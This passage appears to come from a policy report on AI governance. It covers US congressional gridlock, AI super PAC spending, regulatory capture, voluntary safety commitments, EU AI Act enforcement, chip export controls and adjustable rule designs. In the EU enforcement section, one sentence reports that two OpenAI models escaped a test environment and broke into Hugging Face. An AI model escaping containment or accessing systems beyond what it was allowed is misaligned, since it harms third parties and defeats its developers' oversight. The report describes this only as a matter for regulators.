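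On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried the same procedure for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, according to Warner's office. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner expected Congress to be away until after the November elections.

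Unanimous consent is a veto point, a stage at which one person can stop a decision. A lobbyist needs to persuade just one senator in a hundred to object, but the objection only stops the bill from moving by this faster route. The majority leader can still schedule time to debate the bill, which then usually needs 60 votes to reach a final vote.

Congress seemed to lack both the time and the votes to pass a bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published on 15 September, before both objections, found that neither party had agreed on a plan and that no bill had enough support. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect any proposal to reach a vote in the time available. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed replacing state laws with a weak federal standard. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan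 AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had already described a dispute over how far a bill should go. Those talks had stalled by the day of Cruz's objection, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that lawmakers were also divided within their own parties.

The two senators' other behaviour suggests motives that may have little to do with AI companies' requests. In an April speech in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), a senator complained that Paul alone was holding up an unrelated "Spy Fridge" bill that 99 senators supported. Cruz blocked another AI bill the day after Warner's. That bill, from fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn, would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill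 on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz was also working on a separate AI bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and may have wanted to keep the subject within his own negotiations. His objections are equally consistent with general opposition to regulation or with industry influence.

Proving capture would require evidence that a company sought the objection and that the senator would otherwise have let the bill pass. Without that evidence, incapacity is the better-supported explanation, because Congress lacked an agreed text and enough votes.

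Industry influence could still help explain why the votes were missing. Roll Call quotes the House speaker, Mike Johnson, as saying that companies "can self-regulate" and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Two years earlier, Wei and colleagues' interviewees had described companies making the same argument about China to policymakers. Companies may have persuaded some members of Congress, but politicians can also worry about China on their own. The industry was not united either, since Roll Call attributes much of the new concern in Congress to warnings from the industry itself.

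### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks, Leading the Future and Public First, dominated spending on AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. Public First supports such regulation.

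*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), puts the two networks' spending in the primaries at $50.7 million. Of this, $21.3 million went towards supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

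Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election, spending $7.4 million by 26 October while reporting $34 million in cash. Only 5% of all direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog group said broke disclosure rules. Such arrangements can make capture harder to prove because outsiders cannot easily see what a payment bought.

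In November, the AI super PACs' largest general-election bet lost in South Carolina, and so did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. But Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, so many of those Republicans might have lost whoever funded them. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that anger about data centres had helped Democrats in some key races. This suggests that the AI industry's support may have hurt candidates in some places, but it does not separate the effect of the money from the national swing.

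Money can influence policy without winning many elections. A legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill has now seen $21.3 million spent on a single House primary, which the author of such a bill lost. The money that Leading the Future has not spent could make the threat of similar spending credible in future. But that threat is weaker if voters punish candidates for accepting the industry's help.

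This spending is an attempt at influence, and the candidates it was meant to help or stop have not yet made any policy. The new Congress will provide a better test. Researchers could compare members who faced heavy AI spending with those from similar districts who did not, and check whether the first group changed position on AI bills. They would have to account for members' earlier views, since donors usually support politicians who already agree with them.

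### Whether safety rules protect large companies

The rival view is that safety rules are themselves a form of capture. This follows from Stigler, because a large AI company could welcome expensive tests or licences that its smaller competitors cannot afford. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies control most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that lawyers, doctors, teachers and other organised groups whose income AI threatens might also use a central regulator to protect themselves.

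If large AI companies wanted such rules as a barrier, they should lobby for them in private. The evidence mostly points the other way. Wei and colleagues found that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private, and that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI. Interviewees also described industry efforts to raise the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act, which would have left fewer models under the strictest rules. Some of the money behind Leading the Future counts against the theory too, because people with a stake in OpenAI would have little reason to fight rules that protected it. (Investors and executives do not always share a company's position, so this is suggestive at most.)

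If the rules reflect capture, they should also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue than they cost large ones. An audit that costs $2 million is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. That difference matters only if small companies have to pay for audits, and several proposals exempt them, including a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would apply only to large frontier developers.

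Finally, there must be potential competitors for the rules to exclude. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one expert thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered beside "billion-dollar training runs". This is a good argument about companies that train the largest models, but it does not apply to firms that adapt an open-weight model for much less. A rule requiring every such firm to test its version as thoroughly as frontier developers test their models could protect the incumbents, whatever its purpose.

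A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may ask lawmakers to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks, which many already do, and would override state laws on AI development for three years. An established company could gain more from the override than it lost from the publication requirement. The bill would be a case of capture only if the public also lost protection and the industry had brought about that loss.

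The rival claim, then, is weak as a general explanation of AI safety rules but more useful as a check on individual rules. Accusations of capture deserve the same scrutiny, because companies can use them to attack rules they dislike. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these accusations are sincere, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as one example. In 2023 the firm announced it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology.

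### From symptoms to remedies

A diagnosis can start by asking whether the body was able to act. If it was not, the immediate problem is incapacity. If it was, a measure that is still advancing suggests slowness. If the body instead weakened or dropped the measure after pressure from industry, capture is the most likely explanation.

The causes can also reinforce each other. If companies help keep a regulator's budget small, the regulator comes to depend on their engineers for information. More staff would then help only if public money paid for them. Wei and colleagues describe companies filling gaps in government funding, including for technical posts. One interviewee thought that extra expertise made congressional offices less likely to adopt the most extreme forms of regulation. That might prevent bad laws or weaken good ones, depending on who trains and pays the experts.

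| Symptom | Likely cause | Evidence to look for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials agree on a rule but spend years drafting and consulting | Slowness | Steady progress, with no major change after industry contacts | Deadlines, or powers agreed in advance |
| Regulators miss breaches or learn of new capabilities from company announcements | Incapacity: missing knowledge | Too few technical staff, or no right to see test results | Publicly funded experts and access to models |
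| One legislator blocks a bill | Incapacity: missing votes, made worse by a veto point | Whether leaders would schedule a vote and whether it would pass | A full vote, or a compromise that wins more support |
| A draft becomes weaker after private meetings | Capture through money or information | Changes that match company requests and reduce public protection | Published drafts, meeting records and donations |
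| Officials accept the industry's description of risks | Capture through information or a shared outlook, or honest agreement | Whether officials change their minds when independent evidence disagrees | Independent testing and advice from a wider range of groups |
| Officials take jobs with companies they oversaw | Possible capture through careers | Decisions that favoured the future employer | Waiting periods and disclosure of job talks |
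| Large companies support a costly rule that small rivals oppose | Possible capture by incumbents | Who pays, and whether the rule makes the public safer | Duties that depend on risk, with exemptions for small firms where risk is low |

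## Whether laws and pledges have changed what developers do

A rule can be timely and free of industry influence and still change nothing, because developers may already be doing what it requires. Some were testing their models and publishing safety policies before any government asked them to. They have commercial reasons to do so, since customers avoid unreliable products and good test results attract buyers. Anyone who credits a rule with this behaviour has to argue that companies would have acted differently without it.

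### How to judge influence

To judge whether a law or pledge changed what developers do, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, known as the counterfactual. They can compare companies that signed a pledge with companies that did not, or the same company before and after a pledge or law. Both comparisons can mislead. Companies tend to sign pledges that suit them, so the signatories may have been more careful to begin with, and much besides the rules changes in a year of AI development. Comparing Europe with America can also mislead, because a developer that finds it cheaper to build one model for the whole world will follow a European requirement everywhere. The two markets will then look the same even if the rule had a large effect.

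The best evidence that laws and pledges have changed what developers do comes from changes that cost money and win no customers, since competition would not have produced them. A change made before anyone proposed a rule cannot be its effect, although companies sometimes act early on a rule they see coming. When several companies make the same change just before a deadline, the deadline is probably the reason.

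A company can respond to a safety rule by training a model differently, adding safeguards or delaying a release. It can also respond by writing a document that describes what it already does. Such documents have some value because a regulator may later hold the company to them, but on their own they do not change the technology.

Evidence that a measure steered AI development is strong if development or release changed at about the right time and in a way that competition would not have caused. It is partial if the measure probably changed only disclosure and procedure, or if development changed but something else could easily explain it. In other cases there is no evidence, but this does not prove that the measure failed, since a company that quietly dropped a risky plan would leave nothing for researchers to find.

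### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models in search of dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

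Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording, and gave a company a point for each item that its own published material showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every item. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

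Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. The paper gives 22.9% in one place, but its scores for individual companies fit only the lower figure. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only those two had red-teamed for every danger on the list. No company met the item on helping citizens understand AI.

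A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep security arrangements private. High scores can also overstate what a company did. The commitment to mark AI-generated images and sound averaged 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that generate them and so met it automatically. On the vaguest items, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it.

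The scores also do not show whether the pledge changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but the market rewards that even without a pledge. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its existing practices already fit the pledge better.

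The pledge's most likely effect is a pair of agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Companies have little competitive reason to give government testers access to their models, and both agreements came after the pledge, so it may have prompted them. But between the pledge and the agreements, the same government also set up the institute and issued an executive order on AI, and either might have been enough to produce the agreements. There is therefore partial evidence that the pledge led developers to give the government access to their models, and no evidence that its other commitments changed what developers do.

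The commitments formally still stand, even though Trump revoked that executive order. The companies had said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, and Congress has passed no such law. The White House never set up a way to monitor compliance, so no official checks whether companies keep the commitments.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next major pledge, made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, was more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to 20. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025 and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

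By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute as having published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Soon after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, had found that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, fell short on at least one part of the pledge.

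*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what the twelve companies had promised in their frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on plans to find dangers not yet identified. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

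Judging a new industry by the standards of older ones is harsh, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better by adopting commitments their peers have already made. The scores measure only written commitments, and a company may be more or less careful in practice.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge could have prompted at most nine others. Several of those nine, including the ones from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, appeared in early February 2025, as the deadline arrived. That timing is good evidence that the pledge led companies to write frameworks.

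It is harder to establish whether the frameworks then changed any models. The best evidence comes from Bengio and colleagues, who describe extra safeguards in several companies' 2025 models to keep them from helping with biological weapons. Such safeguards cost money and sometimes get in the way of legitimate users, so competition alone does not easily explain them, though fear of a scandal or a lawsuit might. Where a company had written its rule before Seoul, the pledge can only have made the rule more embarrassing to drop.

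The frameworks also leave companies a lot of discretion. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and several measure risk relative to what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments became weaker in later versions without clear justification.

The evidence that the Seoul pledge changed what developers do is therefore partial, but the pledge may have had a larger indirect effect. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must now supply their frameworks to the AI Office, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Those rules would have been harder to write if the companies had not already drafted frameworks.

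### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models.

Euronews reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the AI code of practice in August 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, also lists Anthropic and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed.

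The European Commission offers companies that sign the EU code of practice less administrative work and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that already did most of what the code requires would therefore gain by signing, so a signature alone is weak evidence that the code changed what the company does. The refusals by Meta and xAI are more informative, because giving up these advantages suggests that they would have found at least some of the code burdensome. Both companies still have to obey the AI Act.

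The code and the Act have produced new paperwork. Developers must now keep technical documentation for regulators and for firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the material they used for training. Competition would hardly have led them to publish the summary, which could help rivals and copyright owners who want to sue, but the summary describes a model that already exists.

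The labelling rules require changes to the products themselves. Since 2 August 2026, companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video have had to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. About 190 organisations had signed a separate voluntary code on labelling by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that OpenAI, one of the signatories, had extended its marking to audio.

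The timing is consistent with the Act having had an effect, but the industry was already moving toward marking. At the end of 2024, the eight companies in Wang and colleagues' study that made image or audio models scored an average of 84% for marking, and many of them followed a common industry standard. The Act may have made the practice more common, and it makes it harder to abandon.

#### Products that Europe got late

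The best-known delays to AI products in Europe involved data protection or competition law rather than laws written specifically for AI. Google delayed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard until July 2023, months after its American and British launch, because Ireland's data protection regulator had raised concerns. Meta withheld its image-reading Llama models from Europe in 2024 amid a dispute over training on Europeans' personal data. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

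All of these decisions came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied. They are strong evidence that European law can affect where companies release AI, but the effect came mainly from privacy and competition law. Companies had reason to take the privacy law seriously because regulators had already enforced it with large fines. The delays did not necessarily make any model safer.

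#### Enforcement so far

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

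The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had recently, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

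By early December these questions had not led to any announced fine or order to withdraw a model. In November civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Checking those declarations requires staff, and the evaluation unit has 36, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

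Four months is too short to call the enforcement a failure, since regulators normally ask questions before they punish anyone. So far the Act has changed what developers document and, to some extent, how they label their output, but no public evidence shows that a developer trained a frontier model differently or held one back because of it. Comparing new models from Meta with those from developers that signed the code could help separate the code's effect from the Act's.

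### Chip controls and China's computing power

US controls on chip exports are easier to judge, because they stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China when it had a clear commercial reason to continue. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied 90% of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of the A100, then a leading Nvidia chip, and of similarly powerful chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, made for China with slower connections between chips. A year later Commerce restricted those too, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic power of its best chip at the time, the H200. In April 2025 Commerce required a licence for the H20 as well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recounts this sequence, which leaves little doubt that the rules led Nvidia to redesign its products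 to fit just inside the limits.

Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s and got computing power equal to about 220,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Smuggling cases in the same report imply a price of about $25,000 for an H100, so the same money would have bought about 720,000 of them. By this rough calculation, the controls reduced the computing power this spending bought by more than two thirds.

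This figure probably exaggerates the loss in some respects. The H20 has unusually fast memory and may beat the H100 at running finished models, though not at training them. Nvidia also might not have had 500,000 more H100s to sell to China. On the other hand, Chinese companies might have spent far more if they could have bought better chips.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated the computing power available to Chinese companies from all sources.

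| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the needs of Chinese models and their users and also arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring, although ChinaTalk warns that both estimates could contain errors that cancel out.

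#### Smuggling and renting

About half of that computing power came from smuggling and renting. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate. That is about a third of China's total by Epoch's count, which excludes rented chips. Epoch combined two methods. One starts from chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains, according to indictments and news reports, and adjusts for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each seems to sell. The alleged cases alone add up to almost 300,000, but the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

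Customs data also point to smuggling on a large scale. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is not proof by itself. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the numbers at a hearing on 3 December. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* examines the questions that remained unanswered.

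Smuggling shows how far buyers got around the controls, but it is also evidence that the controls made chips harder to get. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which nobody would pay if the legal supply met their needs.

Renting chips was generally legal if neither their owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of these chips in an audit, but later said it had located substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. In November 2026, four years after the first controls, the Commerce Department closed the rental loophole,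 required licences for five countries where diversion is common, and blacklisted Megaspeed.

#### Reversals in Washington and Beijing

American export policy has been inconsistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide framework for exports of advanced chips and models. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The administration lifted the restrictions on the H20 chip in July 2025 and allowed sales of the more powerful H200 that December.

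These reversals let fewer chips into China than they might have. Beijing restricted imports of the H20, and Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. China's government wants its companies to rely on Chinese chips, so the current shortage is partly its own choice. Dropping every American control now would therefore not give China the computing power it would have had if the controls had never existed.

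Chinese developers have also limited the effect of the controls by substituting domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes strong Chinese models that run on Huawei and Cambricon chips, and a few that developers have started to train on domestic chips. It links the controls to faster Chinese chip production, though the evidence is only a correlation, and Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance before 2022. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that domestic chips were often defective and were spread among many developers, which made very large training runs difficult.

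Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how much difference policy could still make. If the United States closes the loopholes, enforces the rules and stops H200 sales, it will have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use in 2027, instead of 6. By 2030 the ratio could be 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or 5 if it grows fast. With looser controls and more legal renting, the ratio falls to between 3 and 5 by 2030. Strict enforcement therefore has a large effect for a few years, after which the ratio depends increasingly on Chinese chip production.

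### The gap between Chinese and American models

A chip shortage matters for AI development only if it affects the models. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Stanford's AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), is more favourable to China and reports a difference of just 2.7% between the two countries' best models. The two findings are compatible, because a small difference in score can take months to make up.

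The gap has not obviously widened as the controls have tightened. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed models on average, according to Epoch AI. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came third on an independent index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Kimi K3 was almost twice the size of DeepSeek's latest model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

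Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage with better methods. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points to DeepSeek's V3 and R1, efficient models built with H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first controls. Evading the controls may also have helped. Financing documents indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, although Grunewald reports that the company disputes the documents.

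Comparing each country's best model also misses some of the effects of a chip shortage. A country with less computing power can still concentrate it on a few strong models, while running fewer experiments and serving fewer users. Followers can also learn from the leaders' published work, which keeps them close even with far fewer chips. The comparison covers only released models, and American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the true gap may be larger.

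Without the controls, Chinese models might have caught up by now, or they might be about where they are. A steady gap of several months is consistent with both possibilities. There is strong evidence that the controls affected what hardware Chinese developers could buy and how much computing power they had, but only partial evidence that they affected the quality of the models.

### Why the chip controls had more force

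Even so, the controls have probably changed the course of AI development more than any safety rule so far, partly because they restrict a physical product that few companies can make. A chip either exceeds the legal limit or does not, and its sale leaves invoices and customs records. Prosecutors have used such evidence to charge several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, in a case involving $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The standard for whether a developer has managed a risk acceptably is much vaguer, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

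The controls also avoided most of the stages at which opponents can block a policy. Congress had already given the executive the necessary powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the Commerce Department could tighten the rules without a new vote. The main targets were Chinese companies, so American AI developers had little reason to object and could gain from weaker rivals. Nvidia, which did have reason to object, lobbied to sell more chips to China. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials. Export controls are subject to industry pressure, but they had powerful supporters in national security circles, which safety rules have mostly lacked.

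Those supporters wanted an advantage over China. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes the controls and investment at home as the two halves of a strategy to widen America's lead in computing power. The controls don't require developers to test models or add safeguards, and American companies, which have most of the world's AI chips, remain free to move as fast as they can.

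The controls may even make AI harder to govern in some ways. The paper on China's open AI ecosystem suggests that scarce computing power and uncertain access to American models may have made people value models they can download and adapt. If so, the controls have indirectly encouraged releases that no government can reverse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

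There is also a safety argument for the controls, which Rhodium Group associates with Anthropic. If AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors, the United States might want to slow its own developers down, but it can safely do so only if China slows down too. On this view, a lead in computing power gives American developers time to be cautious. But the export rules don't require them to use the time that way, and a company could just as easily use its lead to get further ahead.

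## Rules designed to change quickly

Legislators can grant powers to regulate AI models in advance, like those used for the chip controls. They set the goal once and leave the parts that go out of date to a faster process, such as an agency's decision or a test result.

### Delegating the technical detail

The most common design is a statute that sets general duties and lets an agency revise the details. For example, the EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations through a delegated act. The change becomes law unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months.

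The weakness of this design is that an agency may not use its power. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that the EU threshold reflected 2023 technology and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note from February had prioritized reviewing the threshold but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

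As more models cross a fixed threshold, a regulator has less time for each one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. If the Act covered all 165, the Commission's evaluation unit, which now has 36 staff, would have four to five models per person. Experts cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶, which would reduce the median forecast to 81. But companies have also lobbied for higher thresholds, so an increase could be a sensible update or a favour to industry.

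American agencies have to follow more procedures. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that creating a new agency could take years. The agency would then usually have to publish each substantive rule for public comment, and a court could strike down criteria it found "arbitrary" or "capricious". Because the right criteria for AI would keep changing, the agency would have to repeat this process often.

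Some governments leave the details to standards bodies, which can be even slower. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Chris Meserole, who heads an industry group for frontier developers, complains that an international standard on AI risk management took four to five years.

This step can be quick, as it was in China. The country's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by the following year a standards committee had turned them into numerical tests, as *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes. A developer needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. These numbers make compliance easy to check, but a developer can train a model to pass the tests without making it safer in other ways.

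An agency can also weaken a strict statute by issuing guidance on how to comply with it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), when a law requires a result, such as preventing a certain harm, regulators tend to go easy on companies that followed the guidance, even if the harm occurs. The duty to achieve a result then becomes closer to a duty to take thorough precautions.

### How the Montreal Protocol changed its own limits

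Countries repeatedly used delegated powers under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1990 its members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Neither step needed a new treaty, because Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol* lets members "adjust" the limits on chemicals it already covers.

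An adjustment starts with expert assessments of the science and the available alternatives. The secretariat sends the proposal to all members at least six months before they meet to decide. Members must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority. At first, that majority also had to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals. According to the text published by UNEP, an amendment agreed in London replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among all other members. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies them.

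Members have also used the procedure for technical corrections. In 1995 they lowered the official ozone-depleting value of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The Commission has the power to make a similar revision to a computing threshold but had not done so by April. A likely reason for the difference is that the Protocol's regular assessments and meetings repeatedly bring the question to people who can vote on it.

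The two six-month periods mean that an adjustment normally takes at least a year. That was fast enough for the ozone layer, which changes over decades, but almost two doublings happen in a year at METR's long-run rate.

The procedure also cannot add a new chemical. That requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Adjustable rules for AI would often have the same limit. If countries had agreed to cap training computation, they could have kept adjusting the cap and still not covered the progress that came from models doing more computation when people use them.

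AI also lacks several of the conditions that helped the Protocol. There is no AI treaty to adjust, and no unit of danger as clear as a tonne of a named chemical. Governments could measure the ozone layer with their own instruments, whereas AI companies hold much of the evidence about their models. Industry found substitutes for CFCs in most uses, so it could keep selling refrigerators, but a company that stops training more capable models has no substitute that earns the same money or gives its country the same military advantage. The Protocol, as amended, also contains a financial mechanism and technology transfer provisions, which helped poorer countries bear the cost. AI does share one advantage with CFCs, since a small number of companies make the product.

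### A trigger from start to finish

With a trigger, lawmakers agree in advance on a test, a threshold and a consequence that follows without a further decision whenever a result crosses the threshold. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes such rules for public bodies, so that a new capability or a pattern of incidents would automatically lead to independent review, tighter access or suspension. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that assigning a model to certain kinds of task could also be a trigger, which would cover models that a company uses internally but never releases.

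The AI Act already contains a trigger, although it tests a model's size rather than its behaviour.

The developer adds up the operations used in training. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 120 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold of 10²⁵.

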